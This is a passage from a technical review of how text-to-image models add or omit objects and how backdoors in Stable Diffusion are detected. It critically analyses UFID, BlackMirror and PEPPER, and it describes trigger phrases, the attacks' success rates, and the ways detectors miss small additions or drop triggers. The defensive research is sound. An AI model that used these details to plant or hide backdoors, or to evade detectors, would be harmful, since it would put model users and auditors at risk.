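The score rose with induced bias in every row, so it reflects a real change, but it is less clear what that change is. Only 2.4% of these prompts contained a word that activates the bias. Even if the scores for those prompts had risen from 0 to 1, the average would have risen by only about 0.024. The average rose by 0.108 for Kandinsky and by 0.057 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of the increase for these two models must therefore come from prompts without such a word, presumably because the alteration also disturbed the models' ordinary behaviour.

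The second test used more natural prompts, taken from captions in COCO, a large collection of photographs. All of them mentioned burgers, coffee or drinks. The four untouched models scored between 0.715 and 0.737, all above the 0.713 that the biased Stable Diffusion 1.5 received in the general test, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used.

Vice and colleagues also applied the procedure to real photographs and their captions. COCO photographs scored 0.745, slightly worse than the untouched models on COCO prompts, and ImageNet photographs, whose labels name only the main subject, scored 0.830. The photographs score poorly because their captions leave out much of what they show, and the measure counts everything left out as an addition. Vice and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't transfer well to photographs for this reason. The same problem affects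 generated images whenever a short prompt leaves the scene open.

The list of "objects" also included words that don't name objects. "Holding", "standing" and "white" were among the ten words the program found most often in the images. An image captioned as a person standing and holding a watch would count as more of a mismatch than one captioned simply as a person with a watch.

### The 2025 study of 103 models

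In their later study, Vice and colleagues applied the measure to 103 public models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They removed common colour words from the captions and matched similar terms such as "sneakers" and "shoes", which would otherwise count as an omission plus an addition. These changes make the scores fairer but not comparable with the scores from 2023.

The average score was about 0.55. The paper describes this as a 55% overlap between prompts and images, but by its own formula the overlap is 45%. General-purpose models averaged 0.52, models tuned for photographic realism 0.54, animation models 0.60 and other art models 0.62. The worst model scored 0.97. Stable Diffusion improved from 0.562 in version 1.4 to 0.535 in version 2.1 and 0.494 in the large variant of version 3.5.

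To track trends over time, the study combines Jaccard hallucination with two other measures of bias. The combined score improved for general-purpose models and got steeply worse for art and animation models. Much of that decline is probably intentional, since a model tuned to draw one character tends to draw that character whatever the prompt. The trend lines stop at the end of 2024, apart from an extrapolation to January 2026, so they don't measure any systems released after 2024.

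Each model produced only 300 images, three for each of 100 objects. If the scores of single images have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a guess, the average of 300 independent images would have a margin of error of about 0.02. Three images of the same object are likely to resemble each other, so the real margin is wider, up to 0.04 if they were identical. Chance would not easily explain the drop from 0.562 to 0.494, but it could easily explain the difference between the medium and large variants of Stable Diffusion 3.5, which scored 0.505 and 0.494.

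### Crossing wordings with seeds

An average over many prompts says nothing about whether one particular addition comes from the wording or from the seed. To find out, a researcher can write several prompt variants, run each with the same set of seeds, and record which objects appear. Let $x_{ws}$ be 1 if the object appears with wording $w$ and seed $s$, and 0 otherwise. With $W$ wordings and $S$ seeds, the presence rate is

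$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{WS}\sum_{w,s} x_{ws}$$

The omission rate for a requested object is one minus its presence rate. The table below uses invented data to show the additions in 16 images of a horse.

| Prompt | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a horse in a paddock" | Rider, fence | Rider, fence | Fence | Fence |
| "a horse in a pasture" | Rider, fence | Rider, fence | Fence | None |
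| "a horse in a field" | Rider | Rider | Rider, fence | None |
| "a horse in a meadow" | Rider | None | None | None |

The rider and the fence each appear in 8 of 16 images, so both have a presence rate of 50%. But the rider depends mainly on the column and the fence mainly on the row. A standard decomposition measures this. Let $\bar{x}_w$ be the presence rate for one wording and $\bar{x}_s$ the rate for one seed:

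$$\sum_{w,s}(x_{ws}-\bar{x})^2 = S\sum_w(\bar{x}_w-\bar{x})^2 + W\sum_s(\bar{x}_s-\bar{x})^2 + \text{remainder}$$

For the rider, the rates for the four seeds are 100%, 75%, 25% and 0%. The total on the left is 4. The seeds account for 2.5 of it, the wordings for 0.5 and the remainder for 1.

| Object | Presence rate | Variation due to wording | Variation due to seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
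| Rider | 50% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Fence | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

The remainder contains combined effects. Seed 3, for instance, gives a rider only with the word "field".

In a small table, wording and seed can each appear to explain a large share of the variation by chance. If eight riders were placed at random in this table, wording and seed would each account for 20% of the variation on average, and the remainder for 60%. The rider's 12.5% share for wording is below that average, so it isn't evidence of an effect. Estimating a presence rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 385 independent images, and images that share a wording or a seed aren't fully independent. Adding seeds would most improve the estimate for the rider, and adding wordings would most improve the estimate for the fence.

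The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same request. The word "paddock" normally implies a fence, so the fence in the first row is arguably not an addition.

Published studies rarely use this design for objects. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) recommends part of it, which is to vary the wording while preserving the meaning and to report whether the requested objects appear as a separate result from image quality. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (2026) fully crossed wordings and seeds, running ten paraphrases with the same ten seeds for each of three scenes. However, it measured how accurately a program could reconstruct an image after working backwards from it to the starting noise, not which objects appeared. For a cat on a wooden table, the average reconstruction quality ranged from 30 to 54 decibels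 depending on the paraphrase, a very large difference. Some other prompts stayed difficult however the researchers worded them.

Average accuracy over a benchmark can stay nearly constant across seeds even when individual images change. *VisualPrompter* (2025) found that accuracy on more than a thousand prompts hardly changed across five seeds, and concludes partly from this that seeds have little effect on content. That doesn't follow, because independent changes in individual images largely cancel out in the average. If each prompt independently had a 60% chance of producing a rider, the average over 1,000 prompts would typically vary by only about 1.5 percentage points between seeds, although whether each image contained a rider would be close to a coin toss.

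### How much the wording matters

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, compare rewordings that change the meaning with rewordings that preserve it. Their benchmark, SemVarBench, groups sentences in threes, for example "a cat chasing a mouse", "a mouse chasing a cat" and "a mouse chased by a cat". A VLM gives each image up to 0.5 points for the right objects and 0.5 for the right relation between them. Let $S(T, I)$ be the score of image $I$ for sentence $T$. For two sentences $a$ and $b$, the difference between their images is

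$$\gamma = |S(T_a, I_b) - S(T_a, I_a)| + |S(T_b, I_b) - S(T_b, I_a)|$$

The final score, SemVarEffect, is $\gamma$ for the changed meaning minus $\gamma$ for the preserved meaning.

Suppose a model draws a cat chasing a mouse for all three sentences. Every image scores 1 for the first and third sentences and 0.5 for the second, so both values of $\gamma$ are 0 and SemVarEffect is 0. But the average alignment is $(1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.83$, which is fairly high for a model that ignored word order. A model that drew all three correctly would score 1 on both measures.

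The 13 models in the study had average alignment scores between 0.6 and 0.8, but the best SemVarEffect was about 0.2. Checking for a list of objects would not detect this failure, because every picture contains a cat and a mouse.

The meaning-preserving half of the comparison is more useful for studying additions and omissions, because it shows how much the picture changes when it shouldn't. But Zhu and colleagues generated only one image per sentence, so they can't separate the effect of a paraphrase from that of the starting noise. *MetaLogic* (2025) has the same problem. It uses an object detector to look for mismatches between the images for logically equivalent prompts, but its 800 pairs of prompts yielded only 1,600 images from FLUX and DALL-E 3 combined.

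Whether paraphrases matter depends on what one measures. *STRICT* (2025), which tests how well models write text in images, tried eight ways of requesting a scanned document or printed note and found no significant differences in performance. *CSF* (2026), a method for identifying which model made an image, uses prompts that name a broad category without specifying an example, and changes only the scene. In its fruit experiment, changing the scene was enough to change which fruits appeared. Rewording a command may thus have little effect even when changing the setting has a large one, which fits the paddock and the meadow.

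If an object rarely appears in images, a test can easily miss a change in its frequency across prompts. *ContextBias* (2026) tested four image models with paraphrased prompts and with changed locations and activities. It classed 95.0% of object labels as invariant, meaning that a statistical test found no significant change in how often they appeared. But the average object label appeared in only 0.3% of images. Such an object would be expected 0.3 times in 100 images, and even if its rate tripled, it would most likely appear once or not at all. Labels for camera properties, such as framing, appeared in 23.5% of images on average, and only 64.9% of them were invariant. The high figure for objects may mostly show that the test couldn't detect a change.

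### When the image reader is wrong

All these rates depend on the model that reads the images. Suppose an object is truly present in a share $p$ of the images, and the reader misses it in a share $m$ of the images that contain it and reports it in a share $f$ of those that don't. The measured presence rate is

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

The table assumes that the reader misses 10% of the objects that are there and falsely reports 5% of those that aren't.

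| True presence rate | Measured presence rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 95% | 85.8% |

The errors hardly change mid-range rates, but they inflate the measured rates of rare additions and rare omissions. In the first row, a rare addition appears more than three times as common as it is, and only 27% of the reported cases are real. In the last row, a requested object appears to be missing from 14.2% of images instead of 5%. Longer checklists produce more false additions. A reader that checks each image for 100 absent objects and wrongly answers yes 1% of the time will report an average of one false addition per image.

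If $m$ and $f$ are known, the formula can be reversed:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}$$

For rare objects, a small error in $f$ can substantially change the corrected rate. If the measured rate is 6.7%, the corrected rate is 3.1% when $f$ is 4%, 2% when $f$ is 5%, and 0.8% when $f$ is 6%.

Comparisons between two generators are safer, as long as the reader has the same error rates on both. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by $1-m-f$, here 0.85, so it is smaller but has the same direction. The error rates may differ when the generators' images look very different. In the 2025 study, BLIP captioned both photographic and animated pictures. If it reads animation less accurately, part of the animation models' higher score comes from BLIP's errors.

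Image-reading models also make errors based on familiar associations. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes POPE, which tests whether these models report objects that are absent from a picture. One version uses absent objects that often appear with those in the picture. A model that associates horses with riders could report a rider on an empty saddle, which is the same addition an image generator is likely to make. The survey also cites evidence that image-reading models make more errors when they must recognise more kinds of object, so counts may be less reliable for crowded images.

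A caption is a summary, so a requested object that it leaves out will look like an omission from the image. Replacing the scene-graph agent's graph with captions lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.26 to between 0.16 and 0.21, and the captions left out objects even when the instructions asked for detail. Direct questions avoid this problem, but the answers depend on the phrasing. *PARC* (2025) tested 22 VLMs and found all of them sensitive to changes in the question or the image. Wordy rephrasings and antonyms were among the most confusing changes to the text.

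One partial remedy is to have the same model describe both the reference image and the generated image. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, had GPT-4o describe simple reference images, used the descriptions as prompts, and had GPT-4o describe the generated images with the same instructions. A model that never mentions shadows will then leave them out of both descriptions. The method can't reveal errors in anything the describing model always overlooks, and a mistake in the first description becomes part of the prompt.

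Readers also need to be tested on generated images, which may contain blends and half-formed objects that photographs don't. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect errors in captions, includes images from five text-to-image models. For a particular study, people can check a random sample of the reader's outputs. The sample has to include both images in which the reader reported the object, to find false reports, and images in which it didn't, to find misses. Zhu and colleagues had three people rate 80 samples from four generators. That may be enough to judge whether a reader's scores broadly follow human opinion, but it is far too small a sample to estimate how often the reader falsely reports an object that appears in 2% of images.

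## Separating benign from implanted content by varying the prompt

Presence rates across prompt variants can also help distinguish benign deviations from implanted content. Suppose a user asks for a dog and gets a cat. If a backdoor caused the substitution, the cat should keep appearing as long as the trigger stays in the prompt, whatever else the user changes. If the cat came from an unlucky seed or competition between words, a small change to the prompt will often bring the dog back. Li and colleagues built *BlackMirror* on the hypothesis that implanted content is more stable across prompt variants than benign deviations are.

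Let $r$ be the share of prompt variants, all containing the trigger, whose images show the same deviation. This is the presence rate for an added object and the omission rate for a missing one. Under the hypothesis, $r$ should be close to 1 for implanted content and clearly lower for most benign deviations. No test of this kind works on a model that adds the same object to nearly every image.

The tester doesn't know what the trigger is, or whether the prompt contains one. Changing a word at random may delete the trigger, and the implanted cat would then disappear just as a benign one would. A useful test therefore has to change the prompt a lot while keeping the trigger intact.

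### How reliably implanted content persists

Some of the best evidence on the persistence of implanted content comes from *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a defence that uses a language model to rewrite prompts so that they won't activate a backdoor in Stable Diffusion. Simple rewriting didn't work. A model with a backdoor that turned a "beautiful cat" into a zebra still drew a zebra when the prompt said "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat). With another backdoor, triggered by "mb pen", the implanted content appeared in essentially every image after random synonym replacement and in at least 99% of images after paraphrasing. The synonym result is weaker evidence because "mb" has no obvious synonym, so part of the trigger may have survived. The zebra result still suggests that a backdoor can respond to phrases close in meaning to its trigger.

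Rewriting the prompt worked better when it moved further from the original meaning but kept the look of the scene, such as changing "latte coffee" to "beige beverage", and when it added harmless details. Such rewriting cut the success rate of the "mb pen" backdoor to 1% or less, but one backdoor with the trigger "latte coffee" still produced its target in 73% to 81% of images.

Implanted content can also disappear when the prompt still contains the trigger. Most of the backdoors succeeded nearly every time with short prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger. When Chew and colleagues used longer prompts based on 100 photo captions, most success rates dropped considerably, and EvilEdit's dropped to zero. The first half of the stability hypothesis is therefore true only for some backdoors and some prompts. A test that adds words to the prompt might weaken an implant, while one that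 removes words might strengthen it.

### UFID: comparing whole images

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, present what they describe as the first unified detector for diffusion models that needs only the inputs and the images, with no access to the model's internals. It adds words and never removes any, so the trigger always stays in the prompt. With the default settings, it works as follows:

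1. The program makes four variants of the user's prompt by appending random phrases, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer".
2. It generates an image from the original prompt and from each variant.
3. An image encoder, by default CLIP, converts each image into a vector $e_i$.
4. The program compares every pair of images and flags the prompt if they are too similar overall.

Up to a constant factor, the score for $n$ images is their average similarity:

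$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Normally the image depends on the input, so changing the input changes the image. An attacker who builds a backdoor is a common cause of the trigger in the input and the target in the image. This creates a second causal path between them, which dominates the ordinary one. Random phrases act on the ordinary path, so they should change harmless images a lot and backdoored ones very little.

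Guan and colleagues support this with a theorem, but the theorem assumes most of what it needs to prove. It concerns models that turn noise into images without a prompt, and it represents the images by simple bell-shaped distributions. Let $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_b$ be the variances of clean and backdoored images, and let $\rho^2$ be the variance of the input noise after the tester has added more. The theorem assumes that $\sigma_c \geq \sigma_b + \rho^2$. According to the proof, the extra noise divides both variances by $\rho^2$, so that

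$$\sigma_c' - \sigma_b' = \frac{\sigma_c - \sigma_b}{\rho^2} \geq 1$$

If $\rho^2$ is 2, variances of 10 and 4 become 5 and 2, so in this model the perturbation halves a gap that already existed. Whether UFID works depends on backdoored images being less varied than clean ones, an assumption Guan and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested it on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on captioned pictures of faces or Pokémon. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with a trigger scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

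| What the backdoor produces | Faces | Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed picture of a cat (VillanDiffusion) | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Images for a preset prompt about a blue-eyed bird (Rickrolling) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| A black-and-white style (Rickrolling) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Toy cats instead of dogs (Personalization) | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Detection was best when the backdoor kept the entire picture fixed. It also depended heavily on the encoder, and replacing CLIP with one trained on ImageNet lowered the AUC for this backdoor on the Pokémon data from 0.94 to 0.64.

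To set the threshold, the program generates one image for each of 20 harmless prompts, calculates each image's average similarity to the others, and takes the highest average. In a narrow collection such as faces, even unrelated prompts give similar pictures, which raises the threshold. The method may work less well for broader collections, where 20 unrelated prompts can produce 20 unrelated scenes and therefore a low threshold. Five images of "a dog on a beach" with different phrases appended still have a dog and a beach in common, so they could easily exceed that threshold even when the phrases are harmless.

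### Why similarity misses a replaced object

A backdoor that only turns dogs into cats still lets the rest of the image vary. Li and colleagues measured the average similarity of images from backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without a trigger in the prompt.

| What the backdoor produces | Harmless prompts | Prompts with a trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed image (VillanDiffusion) | 0.817 | 0.945 | 0.128 |
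| Cat instead of dog (Rickrolling) | 0.799 | 0.931 | 0.132 |
| Cat instead of dog (BadT2I) | 0.748 | 0.757 | 0.009 |
| Inserted patch (BadT2I) | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.018 |
| Black-and-white style (BadT2I) | 0.748 | 0.764 | 0.016 |
| Black-and-white style (Rickrolling) | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.007 |

For the BadT2I cat, the difference is less than a tenth of the difference for the fixed image. Harmless prompts range from 0.748 to 0.817 depending on the model, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. The two backdoors that replace a dog with a cat behave very differently. Rickrolling's version can redirect the whole prompt, which probably explains why its images are so alike.

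Chew and colleagues tested UFID and came to a similar conclusion. When UFID filtered the prompts, 21% to 37% of images from one kind of object-replacement backdoor still showed the backdoor's target, compared with at most 17% for VillanDiffusion. UFID also seemed to do well against EvilEdit, but that backdoor hardly worked on the long prompts used in those tests, even without UFID.

Guan and colleagues had found that their scores barely separated harmless prompts from prompts that activated BadT2I. They proposed adding a second score, which rises when the image matches the prompt poorly, as measured by CLIP. With it, the AUC for BadT2I was 0.94 for replaced objects, 0.90 for patches and 0.86 for styles, using 100 prompts of each type.

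Li and colleagues' measurements make those results somewhat surprising. The average match between prompt and image fell only from 0.321 to 0.305 when BadT2I turned a dog into a cat, and it barely fell for the patch and the style. They describe UFID only as a test of similarity between images, so they appear to have compared *BlackMirror* with the version of UFID that lacks the second score. A detector that used only the match between prompt and image did worse than UFID on average.

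### BlackMirror: following individual objects

*BlackMirror* looks for one deviation that persists, whatever happens to the rest of the picture. For replaced objects, it works in six steps.

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, $P$.
2. A VLM lists the objects in the image several times, and a majority vote gives the final list, $I$.
3. The program compares the two sets. Objects in both are safe, and the additions ($I \setminus P$) and omissions ($P \setminus I$) are candidates.

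4. It creates variants of the prompt by randomly removing safe objects, and generates $N = 5$ new images.
5. For each candidate and each new image, it has the VLM answer whether the image contains the object. The VLM assigns a score to each possible answer, $l_{\text{yes}}$ and $l_{\text{no}}$, and the program converts them into a probability of "yes":

$$s^{(i)}(o) = \frac{e^{l_{\text{yes}}^{(i)}}}{e^{l_{\text{yes}}^{(i)}} + e^{l_{\text{no}}^{(i)}}}$$

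6. It averages each candidate's probabilities over the new images to get $\bar{s}(o)$. An addition scores $\bar{s}(o)$, a missing object scores $1 - \bar{s}(o)$, and the program takes the largest score:

$$\bar{s}(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s^{(i)}(o)$$

$$s_{\text{final}} = \max\left\{\max_{o \in I \setminus P} \bar{s}(o),\ \max_{o \in P \setminus I} \left[1 - \bar{s}(o)\right]\right\}$$

If $s_{\text{final}}$ exceeds 0.999, the program raises an alarm.

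Suppose the prompt is "a dog with an umbrella beside a bench" and the image shows a cat, an umbrella, a bench and a tree. The umbrella and the bench are safe. The cat, the tree and the missing dog are candidates. The variants might be "a dog beside a bench", "a dog with an umbrella" and "a dog", plus any trigger that the original contained. With invented probabilities for the five new images, the calculation looks like this:

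| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat present | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Dog absent | 0.9990 | 0.9950 | 0.9998 | 0.9970 | 0.9997 | 0.9981 |
| Tree present | 0.9999 | 0.0200 | 0.9998 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.4119 |

The cat triggers the alarm. The missing dog alone would not have triggered it, even though the VLM rates it almost certain that none of the five images contains a dog.

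Two separate checks run at the same time on the same new images, one for inserted patches and one for imposed styles. The VLM assesses whether any region looks pasted in, and it classifies the artistic style as one of six listed styles or "none". An alarm from any of the three checks is enough. The experiments used black-and-white, pixel art and oil painting, which are all on the list, so the results don't show how the program would handle an unlisted style.

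### Results

Li and colleagues tested eight backdoors. The table gives the false positive rate and the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that the detector catches).

| What the backdoor does | F1, UFID | F1, BlackMirror | False positives, UFID | False positives, BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat (BadT2I) | 66.67 | 86.96 | 52.00% | 14.29% |
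| Cat to zebra (EvilEdit) | 60.87 | 85.71 | 37.93% | 10.34% |
| Dog to cat (PaaS) | 62.96 | 97.78 | 51.85% | 0.00% |
| Dog to cat (Rickrolling) | 94.59 | 98.04 | 60.00% | 4.00% |
| One fixed image (VillanDiffusion) | 90.91 | 80.00 | 0.00% | 28.12% |
| Inserted picture of a tower (BadT2I) | 68.85 | 90.57 | 60.00% | 16.00% |
| Black-and-white style (Rickrolling) | 62.50 | 90.91 | 68.42% | 20.00% |
| Black-and-white style (BadT2I) | 70.97 | 85.71 | 60.00% | 28.00% |
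| Mean | 72.29 | 89.46 | 48.78% | 15.09% |

*BlackMirror* did better than UFID on everything except the fixed image. Two of UFID's F1 scores don't match the precision and recall in the same table, but correcting them hardly changes its mean. Using the same VLM directly as a detector gave a mean F1 of only 69.32, so the improvement doesn't come simply from using a good VLM.

A second round with other targets gave similar means, 88.49 for *BlackMirror* and 58.72 for UFID. UFID's false positive rate on the fixed-image backdoor rose from 0% in the first round to 66%, so it isn't dependable even in its best case. *BlackMirror* did worst on a backdoor that turned motorbikes into bikes, detecting only 52% of the triggered prompts. The comparison step may be the cause, because the language model is instructed to treat two labels as the same object if one is a typical instance of the other, and "bike"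 can mean a motorbike.

Removing the persistence check raised the mean false positive rate from 15.09% to 93.06%. The rest of the detector stayed the same, so this is good evidence that new images help it avoid flagging harmless prompts. The comparison doesn't show that five images are needed, or that checking for persistence across them lowers the rate.

### More images or more certainty

Even one new image removes most false alarms. The table shows the false positive rate by number of new images.

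| New images | Dog to cat (BadT2I) | Fixed image (VillanDiffusion) | Tower (BadT2I) | Black-and-white (Rickrolling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.00% | 56.25% | 32.00% | 20.00% |
| 2 | 21.43% | 50.00% | 20.00% | 20.00% |
| 3 | 17.86% | 34.38% | 16.00% | 24.00% |
| 4 | 17.86% | 31.25% | 16.00% | 20.00% |
| 5 | 14.29% | 28.12% | 16.00% | 20.00% |

For the BadT2I cat, the rate was 100% without any check, 25% with one new image, and 14.29% with four more. For the black-and-white style, extra images made no difference.

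With five images, a single probability below 0.995 is enough to keep the average under the threshold of 0.999 and prevent an alarm. If one image clearly lacks the object, the average can't exceed 0.8, so thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 would also require the object in every image. The three thresholds differ only in how certain the VLM has to be.

| Threshold | Dog to cat (BadT2I), recall | False positives | Cat to zebra (EvilEdit), recall | False positives |
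|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50.00% | 100% | 41.38% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 35.71% | 100% | 31.03% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 28.00% | 95% | 17.24% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 14.29% | 86% | 10.34% |
| 0.9999 | 50% | 14.29% | 81% | 10.34% |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts false positives by more than half for both backdoors. The VLM's certainty must account for much of this drop, since a clear absence would fail either threshold. In the BadT2I test, one new image with a threshold of 0.999 gave fewer false positives (25%) than five new images with a threshold of 0.9 (35.71%). A VLM can easily confirm that there is a cat in the middle of a picture, but it may be less certain about half a tree at the edge. *BlackMirror* may therefore be detecting prominence as well as stability, which would be a disadvantage against a backdoor that adds something small.

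Recall on BadT2I rises from 84% to 90% when the threshold goes up from 0.99 to 0.999. A higher threshold can't raise recall on fixed data, so the BadT2I figures can't all come from the same results. Li and colleagues also chose 0.999 by comparing results on attacks from the main test, which probably makes those results slightly optimistic. The mean false positive rate of 10.96% on the second round of targets is reassuring on this point.

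### How often a benign deviation passes by chance

A simple calculation shows why it helps to require the deviation in every image. Suppose a benign addition has a presence rate $p$ among the prompt variants, and the images are independent. Once the object has appeared in the original image, the probability that it also appears in all $N$ new images is $p^N$. With several independent candidates, the probability that at least one passes is

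$$1 - \prod_j \left(1 - p_j^N\right)$$

In the experiments, an average of 3.14 candidates reached this stage, so the table uses three. It assumes that all three candidates have the same presence rate and that the VLM makes no mistakes.

| Presence rate | One candidate, five images | Three candidates, five images | One candidate, ten images | Three candidates, ten images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
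| 80% | 33% | 70% | 11% | 29% |
| 90% | 59% | 93% | 35% | 72% |
| 98% | 90% | 99.9% | 82% | 99% |

Five images are enough to dismiss most additions that appear about half the time. They do little to rule out an object that the model adds 90% of the time, and with three such candidates a false alarm is almost certain. Taking the largest score makes this worse, because one stable deviation is enough to flag a harmless prompt.

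A low average false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how stable benign deviations usually are. For example, a rate of about 7% could arise if every prompt had three candidates with presence rates near 48%, or if 12% of prompts had one candidate with a presence rate of 90% and the other prompts had nothing stable. In the second case, the same prompts would tend to cause false alarms repeatedly, so the detector would be far less reliable than average for users who write them.

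Strictness also makes implanted content easier to miss. A backdoor that succeeds in 98% of images passes all five 90% of the time, but one that succeeds in 70% does so only 17% of the time. *BlackMirror*'s mean recall of 95.42% suggests that nearly all the backdoors in the main test worked almost every time. The test prompts were mostly short, such as a sentence about a dog in the snow. Longer prompts weakened several backdoors in Chew and colleagues' experiments, so recall might be considerably lower for the detailed prompts that many people write. Removing safe objects could partly offset this by shortening the variants.

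The images may not be independent either. If they shared a seed, the same starting noise might produce a rider in all five, and the probabilities in the table would be too low.

### Removing objects changes more than the wording

The variants in *BlackMirror* are simpler requests than the original. If a model leaves the dog out of "a cat and a dog", the cat is safe and the program can remove it from the prompt, leaving "a dog", which nearly any model can draw. Chang and colleagues found omissions far less common with one object than with two. The dog would probably come back because it no longer has to compete with the cat, not because its absence was unstable.

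Something similar can happen with additions. When "a horse in a field" produces a rider, the horse is safe, and removing it from the prompt also removes the most likely cause of the rider.

This is useful for a detector because it clears harmless prompts that simple repetition would not, but it's less useful as evidence for the stability hypothesis. Suppose a model leaves out the dog in 90% of images for a particular prompt. If the prompt were run five times, all five images would lack a dog 59% of the time. The omission is stable by any ordinary measure, yet *BlackMirror* would probably treat it as unstable. To separate the two effects, one could run the original prompt with new seeds, then paraphrases that keep every object, and then the shortened prompts. Li and colleagues report results only for the shortened prompts.

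Removing safe objects from a prompt can also remove the trigger. Li and colleagues assume that an object the model has drawn correctly is unrelated to the trigger, which makes sense if a backdoor replaces a dog with a cat. The assumption may be wrong if a backdoor adds an object instead. Chew and colleagues mention a backdoor that inserts the McDonald's logo when a prompt contains "delicious burger". If the picture shows both a burger and the logo, the burger counts as safe, and a variant without it may no longer contain the trigger. One such variant among the five could be enough for the method to classify the prompt as benign. The object-level tests all involved replacements, so they don't show how often additions would cause this error. UFID avoids the problem by leaving every word in place.

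### How much the tests can show

The published percentages are probably based on far fewer prompts than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues describe generating 200 prompts for each pair of original and target objects, half of them with a trigger. But *BlackMirror*'s main results are all consistent with 50 prompts per backdoor. A false positive rate of 14.29% is 4 out of 28, 10.34% is 3 out of 29, and 28.12% is 9 out of 32. The precision and recall figures fit the same totals, except for one recall figure that looks like a misprint. For 200 prompts to produce these percentages, every count in all eight tests would have to be a multiple of four, which is unlikely. The paper doesn't confirm this inference.

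If it's right, the individual rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 28 is roughly 6% to 32%. Combining all eight tests gives 33 false alarms from 216 prompts, or 15%, with an interval of about 11% to 21% if the prompts were independent. *BlackMirror*'s lead over UFID is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but most of the differences between individual backdoors could be due to chance.

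The paper's text also states that false positive rates stayed below 5% for the BadT2I and EvilEdit object replacements, but its table gives 14.29% and 10.34%.

The way the researchers decided which prompts were benign also complicates the results. A trigger doesn't always work, so they had a VLM check each image for the backdoor's target. If it didn't find the target, they counted the prompt as benign even though it contained a trigger. The totals suggest that they began with 25 prompts of each kind and relabelled three for BadT2I and seven for VillanDiffusion. Depending on how many of the relabelled prompts the detector flagged, the false positive rate for prompts that never had a trigger could be from 4% to 16% for BadT2I, and from 8% to 36% for VillanDiffusion. Relabelling also removes the backdoor's failures from the calculation of recall. That's reasonable for a filter that only has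 to stop unwanted images, but it hides the cases in which implanted content was unstable.

The share of triggered prompts in the experiments is also unrealistically high. If 100 out of 10,000 prompts had a trigger, a detector with *BlackMirror*'s mean recall and false positive rate would catch about 95 of them and raise about 1,500 false alarms. Only 6% of its alarms would be correct, compared with a mean of about 85% in the experiments.

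*BlackMirror* takes about 25 seconds per prompt, roughly 6% longer than UFID, so larger tests are feasible, and recent studies of other detectors are already much larger. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack and included UFID in its comparisons. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the interval around a rate of 14.29% would narrow to about 12% to 17%. The study also tested newer models, including Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, whereas all of *BlackMirror*'s results come from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Newer models leave out fewer objects, which should mean fewer benign candidates, but those that remain may be more stable. Newer backdoors are also a problem, because existing detectors that examine individual prompts do substantially worse against subtle triggers,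 according to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026).

UFID and *BlackMirror* both judge one prompt at a time. *TokenScanner* (2026), which presents a method for auditing small add-on models directly, points out that such detectors need a prompt that contains the trigger. A harmless prompt that passes the test does not show whether the model has a backdoor.

The most important missing comparison is with an untampered model. Li and colleagues ran the harmless prompts on models that already contained a backdoor, and the training that implants a backdoor can also disturb a model's ordinary behaviour. Vice and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023, when mismatches increased even for prompts that shouldn't have activated the induced bias. Running the same harmless prompts on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 would show how often its own deviations pass the persistence check.

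## When stability misleads

The stability hypothesis predicts that benign deviations come and go when the prompt or seed changes, while implanted content persists. In real cases, either kind can persist or come and go.

| Origin | Low stability | High stability |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | A rider who appears with some seeds; a dog that a cat crowds out | Nurses drawn as women; clocks showing ten past ten; memorised pictures |
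| Implanted | A backdoor that fails with long prompts; poisoning that leaks weakly into related prompts | A fixed picture that appears with a trigger; a logo that appears without one |

The hypothesis is correct for cases in the top left and bottom right. Cases in the top right cause false alarms, and those in the bottom left go undetected.

### Defaults that rarely change

Kasaei and Rohban gave no figures for their example of a doctor who is consistently a man. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports figures from 50 images per profession for each model. Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade drew the doctor as a man every time, and Emu did so in 88% of images. Fifty out of fifty is compatible with a true rate as low as about 93%, but even at that rate the man would be far more stable than a rider who appears in 60% of images.

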